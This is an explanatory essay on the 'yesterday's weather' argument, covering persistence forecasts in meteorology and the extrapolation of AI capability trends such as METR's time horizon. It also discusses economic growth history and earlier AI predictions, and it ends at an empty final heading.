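# The "yesterday's weather" argument and when extrapolating AI progress fails

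## What the "yesterday's weather" argument is

The "yesterday's weather" argument is the inference that what has held recently will hold in the near future. Programmers use it to plan a week's work, and meteorologists use it as a baseline for judging more sophisticated forecasts. In debates about AI, people use it to predict what systems will be able to do in a year or two. It requires only a record of past behaviour and the assumption that whatever produced the record is still at work, not a theory of why that behaviour occurred. The same inference leads people to opposite conclusions about AI. Some expect little to change because little has changed so far, while others expect fast improvement because improvement has been fast for years.

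The name comes from Extreme Programming, a way of developing software in short cycles with a new plan for each. *Planning Extreme Programming* (Beck and Fowler, 2000) has a chapter called *Yesterday's Weather*, which gives the rule "assume you'll do as much this week as you did last week." Teams use the rule to decide how much work to commit to in each cycle. Beck and Fowler wanted to keep teams from promising too little or too much, since programmers who have promised too much know they will fail and do poor work.

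*Yesterdays Weather* (Fowler, 2004) tells the story behind the phrase. A country spends a vast sum on a computer system to predict the weather and proudly announces that it is right 70% of the time. Someone then works out that predicting the same weather as the day before would be right 69.5% of the time. The moral is that a crude method can be almost as accurate as a complicated one. Fowler only thinks the story came from something read at school, and names neither the country nor the machine, so it is better taken as a parable than as data.

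No AI forecaster seems to have coined the phrase for arguments about AI, where it is a label for a common form of reasoning. The original rule already allows for change, because a team that finishes ten units of work every week keeps a constant pace while the total amount of finished work grows.

### The persistence forecast

Meteorologists call the weather version a persistence forecast. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology defines it as a forecast that the future weather will be the same as the present weather, and says forecasters often measure other methods against it, especially over very short periods. The other usual baseline is climatology, the historical average for the time of year. According to *The "Climatology" Technique*, Northern Vermont University's material for students, a forecaster who cannot beat both baselines has shown no skill.

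Persistence works over short periods because weather systems are large and take time to pass. Someone under a big area of high pressure at noon will probably still be under it at two o'clock. It also works better in some places than others. *Air masses and fronts*, a teaching module, recommends it for Hawaii and San Diego and warns against it in most of the middle latitudes, where the weather often changes a lot from day to day.

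*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly persistence, the forecast that repeats today's value, loses accuracy. It scored several methods on the world's weather in 2017 and 2018. For the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, persistence had a typical error of 4.23 degrees Celsius three days ahead and 4.56 degrees five days ahead. Using the average for the calendar week gave an error of 3.50 degrees in both cases. Persistence became less accurate than that average between the first day and the second. The main European physical model, which computes how the atmosphere will move, had errors of 1.36 degrees at three days and 2.03 degrees at five.

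To see when persistence should beat forecasting the seasonal average, let V be the variance of the temperature around that average, and let ρ be the correlation between today's departure from the average and the departure on the day to be forecast. Persistence, which repeats today's value, has a mean squared error of 2V(1 − ρ), while forecasting the average has a mean squared error of V. Persistence is therefore more accurate exactly when ρ is above one half, and ρ falls as the forecast looks further ahead. A forecast that keeps only the fraction ρ of today's departure has a lower error than either, V(1 − ρ²). Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, complained that meteorologists had known for some thirty years that such a blend beats both baselines but had hardly used it.

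The half-point gap in Fowler's parable is a poor description of modern weather forecasting. According to Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, official American forecasts of the daily high three or four days ahead miss by 3 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit on average, and forecasts often lose all skill by the ninth or tenth day. Recht (2026), in *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In*, says that accurate forecasts reached about one day further ahead with each decade between 1985 and 2020. Weather models are chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, which may limit how far ahead any computer can forecast accurately. Within that limit, a good model of causes is much more accurate than persistence, which is strongest where nobody has such a model.

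### Trends, regimes and breaks

Suppose that some quantity, measured once a month, has run 10, 12, 14, 16, 18. A persistence forecast for every later month is 18, the latest value. A trend extrapolation assumes that the quantity will keep changing at its recent rate, here 2 a month, and so gives 20, then 22, then 24. Now suppose that growth speeds up:

| | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
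| Persistence forecast made in month 5 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Trend extrapolation made in month 5 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Actual value | 23 | 28 | 33 |

A regime is a period in which the process behind a series stays the same. Months 1 to 5 belong to a regime of growth by 2 a month, and the later months to a regime of growth by 5. The change between them is a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process, after which the old pattern no longer predicts the series. If the last three values had been 23, 22 and 24, the jump in month 6 would have been a passing disturbance, and the old trend would have predicted the next two months exactly. In month 6, nobody could have told from the 23 alone which of the two had happened. Fitting a straight line to all eight months doesn't solve the problem, because the line rises by about 3.2 a month, which isn't the growth rate in either regime.

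Many quantities in AI grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Extrapolating the trend in a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 16 as the next value, and this kind of growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Weather forecasters treat extending a trend and repeating the present as separate methods; The Tech's *Persistence Presents Problems* (2007) lists both. Extending a trend rarely helps forecast temperature, because temperatures seldom rise or fall in a straight line for more than a day (Olson, *We can only forecast the weather a few days into the future*, 2014). Measures of AI capability, by contrast, have climbed for years, so a forecaster who repeated the latest value would have been too low again and again.

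### Two opposite uses in debates about AI

The case for expecting little change rests on a long record of disappointed prophecy. People often announce that a technology is about to overturn ordinary life, and on the appointed date ordinary life usually looks much as it did the year before. Firms, laws and habits move slowly even when the technology moves fast. Someone who says that next year's economy will resemble this year's will be right in most years, and whoever forecasts a break owes a reason why this year is different. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take that long to absorb a new tool. (This is a claim about causes as well as precedent, so it is stronger than bare persistence.)

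The weaknesses of current models encourage the same expectation. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But a model's failures today are weak evidence of what its successor will fail at, and people who relied on such evidence have a poor record of predicting AI progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness."

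The blogger Scott Alexander made the opposite case in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He grants that exponential growth must eventually flatten into an S-curve, but points out that this doesn't tell us when, and that forecasters who expected it to flatten right away have often been wrong. He thinks it is best to understand the process well enough to calculate where growth will stop. Anyone who can't do that should assume by default that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. Those who predict a halt must then either produce a model of the process or explain why they reject the default.

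The standard example of such a forecast is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It extends a six-year trend to project that AI systems will be able to do month-long software tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but warns that the trend might change. Even people who distrust AI timelines accept a modest version of the method. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a trend steady for many years often continues for another year or two. But it objects that nobody knows which level on the trend line matters.

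Both camps extrapolate, but one holds the state of the world constant and the other holds the speed of improvement constant. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolation with reasoning from first principles, based on things like the computing resources of the human brain or the data available for training.

### The time horizon

An estimate of how fast AI is improving is only as reliable as the measure it uses. People in these debates most often cite METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

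To build it, Kwa and colleagues gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software. A short one, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A long one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where they had no successful times, they estimated the length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

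Models fail more often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. h and β are fitted to each model's results. When t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

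The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6. If a model has that slope and a horizon of one hour, a two-hour task is one doubling longer, so its chance of success is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer, and the chance is 14%. For an 80% chance, the task must be about 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or 12 minutes long. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

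The well-known trend line plots each model's horizon against its release date. It rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, though the pace may have quickened since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is still fast and is getting harder to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The method therefore does not build in the exponential growth. The growth also does not depend on one set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

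A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

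The smooth curve can also hide uneven results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. As *How to game the METR plot* explains, it failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. As METR (2026) acknowledges in its notes on the measure's limitations, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

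A more serious problem with extending the trend line is that equal multiples of time are not equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The test set can also lack tasks long enough to measure stronger models. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set, and its November 2026 update added longer tasks.

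### The capabilities index

A capabilities index covers far more than software tasks. It gives each model a single score, estimated from the model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the top, which makes it hard to tell which models are better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The research group Epoch AI uses this method, with different units, in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

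The formula resembles the one for the time horizon:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once, so difficulty is estimated from the scores rather than from how long the tasks take people.

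Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose α is 1 throughout, and a model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, the model's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Now suppose a second model was tested only on the easy benchmark and a third only on the hard one, and each scored 50%. The third model is two units more capable than the second, even though they have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that there would be plenty of these links.

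The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set both using an old benchmark called WinoGrande. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A single score hides some differences in ability. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores implied, and worse on a test that uses images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

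Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can combine many benchmarks, but its units are harder to interpret than the time horizon's, which are human working time. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures move together closely. Each time the index rises by a given number of points, the time horizon multiplies by a fixed factor, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, which looks unremarkable on the index but corresponds to time horizons growing more than sevenfold every year.

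## Deciding which quantity is assumed to stay the same

A forecaster who assumes that the future will resemble the past still has to choose which quantity stays the same. A persistence forecast holds the level constant, while a trend extrapolation holds the growth rate constant. A third option is to assume that the growth rate will keep rising as it has been, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. All three are versions of the "yesterday's weather" argument, but their predictions can differ more than tenfold within a year.

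### Five hours, one year later

Suppose the best AI model has a 50% time horizon of five hours, and someone wants to know what the best model will manage in twelve months. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes facing this question in January 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. If the doubling time d stays constant, the horizon after a time t is

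H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon. With five hours and twelve months, the choices work out as follows:

| What stays constant | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|
| The level | 5 hours |
| A doubling time of 7 months | about 16 hours |
| A doubling time of 135 days | about 33 hours |
| A doubling time of 3.6 months | about 50 hours |

The long-run doubling time since 2019 is seven months. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gives 135 days, and Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months in November 2026. Each could be called "the recent rate", but after one year the fastest gives a time horizon three times as long as the slowest. After two years it is more than nine times as long, at roughly 500 hours compared with 54.

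Holding the acceleration constant gives bigger numbers still. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, with an equation in which the growth of a quantity A depends on its size:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε)

This is ordinary exponential growth when ε is zero, but when ε is positive, the percentage growth rate rises as A gets larger. With ε at 0.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. Applied to the five-hour horizon, the equation gives about 130 hours at twelve months, compared with 32 hours for a steady 4.5-month doubling. No real horizon can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before 16.65 months.

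Even "doubling time" is ambiguous once growth accelerates. In the calculation above, 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, and the first doubling takes 3.94 months. If we instead assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the explosion moves to month 19, and the horizon at twelve months falls from 130 hours to about 65.

Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from five hours and assumed two doublings a year, a rule of thumb that gives 20 hours, then added a little in case the pace had picked up. She later noticed that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months during 2025, which would have given 54 hours, well above her 80th percentile. She also dated the five-hour measurement to the start of January, although the model measured, Opus 4.5, came out on 24 November.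 Including those five weeks would add about 2 hours to the extrapolation at the long-run rate and nearly 15 at the 2025 rate. By March a newer model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and she was guessing more than 100 hours by December.

The starting value deserves as much suspicion as the rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 16-hour forecast could then be anything from 7 to 38 hours with no change in the trend. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which is eight months of progress at the slow rate and four at the fast one.

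### Where the window starts and ends

Most of the disagreement about rates comes from the window, the stretch of past data to which the trend is fitted. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three different starting years, and the last column here applies each to the five-hour example:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Five hours becomes, in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 18 hours |
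| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 35 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 87 hours |

A long window averages out the luck of individual measurements, but it may mix an old regime with the current one. A shorter window avoids this but makes the estimate depend on a few models. Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time shows the risk of a short window. It matched the first part of 2025, but Greenblatt observed that the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by slower growth. He therefore compromised and expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would take five hours to 22 in a year. By the end of 2025, the year's pace looked faster than 135 days. Cotra now thinks she should have used only the previous year to forecast the next one. That rule would have worked well for her in 2026, but it comes from a period of acceleration and would mislead after a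 one-off jump.

The first and last points of a window can also distort the result. *Time series forecasting for global temperature*, a blog post by a self-described newcomer to climate science, works through a record that begins in 1850. Subtracting the first temperature from the last gives warming of about 0.54 degrees Celsius per century. A regression line, which uses every year, gives about 0.4. The post also finds that warming nearly stopped after 1998 and asks whether the climate models had failed. But 1998 was an unusually hot year because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, so any line that starts there will look too flat. (The post argues that this could not explain the whole slowdown. The decade after it appeared was far warmer than 1998.)

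Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or longer had measured human times; the rest relied on estimates. A forecaster who takes the starting value from one task set and the rate from the other is extrapolating a trend that nobody has observed on either set.

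### Scales, ceilings and record-setters

The same data give different forecasts on an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one. On METR's newer tasks, the time horizon was 121 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Extending a straight line through those two points for another year gives about 11 hours on the ordinary scale and about 26 on the logarithmic one. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic scale for this measure.

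That reason does not extend to "capability" in general. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that any claim about how fast AI is improving needs an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, the data cannot settle whether progress is accelerating, because stretching or squeezing parts of the vertical axis can turn a steady line into an accelerating one. The uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks illustrates this problem. Lewis's objection is weaker against a forecast about a specific measure. Someone who predicts a METR reading of 50 hours can be right or wrong without knowing how much better a 50-hour model is than a 5-hour one.

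Benchmarks with a maximum score of 100% create a different problem. Suppose a model starts at 50% and improves by one unit a year on the scale that the capabilities index uses. Its later scores are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, although the underlying improvement never slows. Someone who extends the raw score in a straight line from the first two years predicts 96% and then an impossible 119%. Someone who sees the gains shrink may conclude that progress has stalled, when the test just has few hard questions left. Leading benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

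Converting scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, straightens this curve but cannot restore information that the test no longer provides. Cotra points out that error bars on an ordinary benchmark shrink as models approach 100%, so the measurement looks most precise when it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The time horizon has no upper limit, so its error bars widen instead. The 12-hour estimate she discusses had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

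A forecast about the best AI system should use systems that were the best when they came out, because including cheap and small models would lower the trend line for reasons unrelated to the frontier. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, fits its trend lines to every frontier model it tested from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. Its graphs also show the Chinese models Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, but the fit leaves them out. In METR's original data, 17 of 33 models set the state of the art.

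A line through only the record-setting models tends to run a little high, because a model is more likely to set a record when measurement error favours it, and a series of records can never fall. The trend can also depend on how "the best" is defined. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew one METR graph using only public models, then only the largest model family of the day, then only Anthropic's Opus models. Depending on the selection, the same data suggest either a steady line or a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

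### The case from long stability

People who expect little change from AI often rely on a much longer series than METR's. The economist Charles Jones notes in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years. His earlier *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995) describes a hypothetical economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast misses by only about 5%, despite the Great Depression, a world war and the arrival of computers.

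This is a trend extrapolation, not a persistence forecast. Growth of 2% a year multiplies income sevenfold in a century, so daily life changed enormously while the rate stayed constant. Applied to AI, the argument is that electricity, cars and computers each looked revolutionary, but none raised the growth rate for long. Each may have kept growth at 2% as improvements to older technologies ran out. On this view, AI is the next such technology, and someone who forecasts 10% or 20% growth is predicting a break in a pattern that held through every earlier invention of the past century.

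William Nordhaus, another economist, looked for signs that the pattern was about to end. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he worked out what the data should show if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. Some of his tests concern what people buy. Total growth is the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If the price of computing halves and people buy less than twice as much, computing's share of spending falls and its fast growth counts for less in the total. A sector that grows by 20% a year adds one percentage point to total growth when its share is 5%, but only 0.4 points when its share is 2%. Runaway growth therefore requires people to shift their spending towards the goods that improve fastest.

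His other tests concern production. If machines can easily replace workers, then as machines get cheaper, a growing share of income goes to their owners and output depends less on the number of workers. Firms can use output to build more machines, which produce more output, so growth can become self-reinforcing. Before that happens, productivity and wages should rise faster and faster, and capital's share of income should grow, as should information technology's share of capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that the crossing point was many decades away.

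Tests of this kind are useful because they specify in advance what would count as a break, but they detect one late. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. It adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in national income, and 1.6 points in the fifth. Nordhaus's data also predate the current AI boom, so his results are good evidence that computing had not started an explosion in economic growth by the 2010s, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

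Jones's explanation of steady growth is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating it. The number of researchers grew many times over during the century in which the growth rate stayed at 2%. If ideas get harder to find, as Jones argues, the rate held steady because the additional researchers offset the growing difficulty. AI that could do research would increase research effort far faster than population growth ever has. Growth still might not speed up, since research also needs experiments, equipment and approvals. But if the steady rate depended on rising research effort, a forecaster who extends that rate should say what will happen to the effort.

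### Earlier AI booms

The other argument from precedent comes from the history of AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. The argument is that if AI researchers have promised too much before, they are probably promising too much now. It assumes that the gap between promise and result stays the same.

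Muehlhauser (2016) examined this record for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and tracked down many of the original predictions. He agrees that a wave of over-optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but he found that people often exaggerate it. Simon's much-quoted claim that machines would, within twenty years, do any work a man can do came in a passage where he also expected people to keep the advantage in many jobs. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that machines would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

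The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Some of the companies' investments paid off. One system that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Few experts at the time were forecasting human-level AI. The slogan that AI always disappoints therefore rests on one clear case of collective over-optimism about general intelligence and one commercial bubble, which is little evidence for treating disappointment as a constant.

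The early forecasters also had no yearly measurements of progress to extrapolate from. Some of them believed that whoever understood chess would have understood human intellect. Their failure is a good reason to distrust a date that rests on a researcher's sense that the main problem is nearly solved. It is a much weaker reason to distrust extrapolation from a six-year series of measurements, which can also fail, but for reasons such as a bad task set or a change in the causes of progress.

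### A longer record, in which the rate changes

The steady 2% looks less permanent against a few thousand years of history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found three growth modes in estimates of world output going back two million years, each with a roughly constant rate. In his fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. After another shift of that size, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a mode might appear within the next century.

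Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a related conclusion by projecting growth forwards in his essay *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Growth at the current rate must therefore eventually end, whether through stagnation, collapse or an explosion of faster growth that reaches the limits sooner. Growth of a few percent a year feels normal only because it has lasted for the few generations that anyone remembers.

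Karnofsky's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that 2% annual economic growth cannot last another 8,200 years. Growth could easily continue at that rate for another fifty years. The essay undermines the idea that 2% growth is a law of nature, but it gives almost no reason to think that growth at this rate will end this century.

Hanson's pattern is more specific and more fragile. It includes only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and two ratios are little evidence for predicting a third. His industrial growth rate is also faster than any the world economy has sustained. At recent growth of around 3% a year, output doubles in a little over twenty years. Hanson's later writing uses about 15 years, which changes the next doubling time from days to weeks or months. The ancient figures are even less reliable. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic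 History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of early population and output are largely guesswork, and that the record fits a single break at the industrial revolution about as well as it fits a long pattern of acceleration. World growth has also slowed since the 1960s, so extrapolating the latest change in the rate would predict a further slowdown.

Only a modest argument survives these objections. Growth rates have changed by a very large factor at least once before, after centuries of stable data. A farmer in 1700 who predicted that the next decade would be much like the last would have been right, and the same prediction would have stayed right for a long time, but nothing in the growth data would have warned him of the eventual change. The century of steady growth is the better guide to national income over the next few years, but it deserves much less confidence as a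 guide to the next fifty.

### Wording a forecast that someone can check

Most of these disputes become manageable once a forecaster writes down five things: the measure, the window, the rate, the date and the range. "AI will keep improving at its current pace" contains none of them. A usable version, with METR's figures, might read:

The 50% time horizon of record-setting models released from 2023 to 2025 doubled every 131 days on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. If it keeps doubling at that rate from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes, the record on 24 November 2026 will be about 37 hours, with an 80% chance of falling between 15 and 100 hours.

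The forecast range should have a basis. METR's interval for that doubling time is 107 to 161 days, and this uncertainty alone gives a range of 26 to 57 hours. The wider limits of 15 and 100 hours are a judgement that allows for a break in the trend and for error in the starting value, which METR put between about 3 and 12 hours.

Forecasts about broader outcomes need the same treatment. Sarma and colleagues found that much of the apparent disagreement about when artificial general intelligence will arrive comes from differing definitions. They recommend tying plans to observable events, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

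METR considers readings over 16 hours unreliable on the task set used in the example above, so a forecast of 37 hours may be correct and still impossible to score. The forecaster also has to say beforehand whether a reading from a newer task set will count, and what happens to the bet if METR stops publishing readings.

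## Estimating how likely the pattern is to break

Extrapolating a trend works only while the conditions behind it last, so a forecaster also needs to estimate the chance that the trend breaks before the forecast date. Most people omit this estimate and are usually right anyway, because breaks are rare. If a trend breaks once every ten years on average, someone who predicts each January that it will last the year is right about 90% of the time, while someone who predicts each morning that it will last the day is right about 99.97% of the time, even though the daily forecaster knows no more about the trend.

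A forecaster who uses the "yesterday's weather" argument also recovers quickly from mistakes. If the weather changes every fifth day, predicting the previous day's weather is wrong one day in five. All the errors fall on the days when the weather changes, which does little harm if the change is from sun to drizzle.

### A high hit rate and no warning

A single error can be fatal. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) observed that domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, but that the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck. If he does so on day 101, the chicken has been right on 100 days out of 101, and on the last morning it has more evidence than ever that food is coming. To predict its death, it would need to know what happened to other chickens or why the man was feeding it, which its record of feedings doesn't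 show.

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander 2022, Astral Codex Ten) makes a similar point about human experts. It describes a security guard who ignores every noise because it is almost always the wind, and a futurist who answers every bold prediction by saying that nothing will change. Each is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with the answer written on it could replace either of them.

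In another of Alexander's examples, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava for faint signs of danger, while others always tell her the volcano is not erupting. She punishes false alarms and promotes the confident advisers. After five hundred years, nobody at court studies the lava anymore, and the volcano erupts. At that rate, the chance of five hundred years without an eruption is 61%, so the confident advisers could easily have kept their perfect record even longer.

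The queen lost useful warnings, even though most of them would have been false alarms. Suppose an honest adviser always notices a coming eruption but also raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet years. Over a thousand years with one eruption, this adviser gives about ten false alarms and is right in 99.0% of years. An adviser who always says no is right in 99.9% of years but never gives the queen a reason to act. After an alarm from the honest adviser, the chance of an eruption is about 9%, up from 0.1%. If evacuating prevents the whole loss, evacuating at every alarm is worthwhile as long as an eruption does more than eleven times as much harm as an evacuation.

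Alexander also worries about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a danger isn't real may hear several experts agree and become 99.999% sure. That hundredfold change in the odds would be reasonable if the experts had each investigated the danger, but if they all used the same heuristic, their agreement adds nothing. People who extrapolate AI trends can make the same mistake. If five forecasters each extend METR's trend line, their forecasts together count as only one piece of evidence.

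The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to each of these examples in *Rock is Strong*. He thinks the rock is a useful prior, meaning a probability to start from before looking at the evidence. A guard who owns the rock will still get up when he hears things being smashed. Mowshowitz also doubts the 99.9% figure. Countries do sometimes become dictatorships, and cryptocurrency became a large business, so a futurist who always denied that anything would change would have been wrong much more often than one time in a thousand.

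Mowshowitz's best objection is that responding to warnings takes resources and can do harm. He estimates that Alexander's doctor, who tells every patient to take two aspirin, would see 160,000 patients in a career and miss three fatal cancers, one of which nobody could have prevented. Saving the other two patients would mean investigating 80,000 people for each life saved, with the false positives and needless treatment that would follow. Similarly, if hurricane warnings are right only 2% of the time, a port may do better to ignore them. He makes an exception for dangers that could kill everyone, such as unsafe artificial general intelligence, because then even a small chance justifies a large expense. He also blames the incentives the queen set, and says she should have rewarded justified warnings even when no eruption followed and become suspicious when years went by without a warning.

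Mowshowitz expects the futurist's Brier score to explode once something surprising happens. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. But this kind of error barely raises it. Over the volcano's thousand years, always forecasting a 0% chance of eruption scores 0.00100, and always forecasting the correct 0.1% scores 0.000999. The honest adviser, who gives 9% in alarm years and zero otherwise, scores 0.00091. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would explode as Mowshowitz expects, because a single eruption after a forecast of 0% makes it infinitely bad.

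Whether 99.9% accuracy is impressive also depends on how often someone has to make the judgement. A former lifeguard commented on Mowshowitz's essay that lifeguards check the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and put the chance that someone was drowning at each check at about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a lifeguard could be right in 99.999% of checks and still miss every drowning.

### How little a quiet record proves

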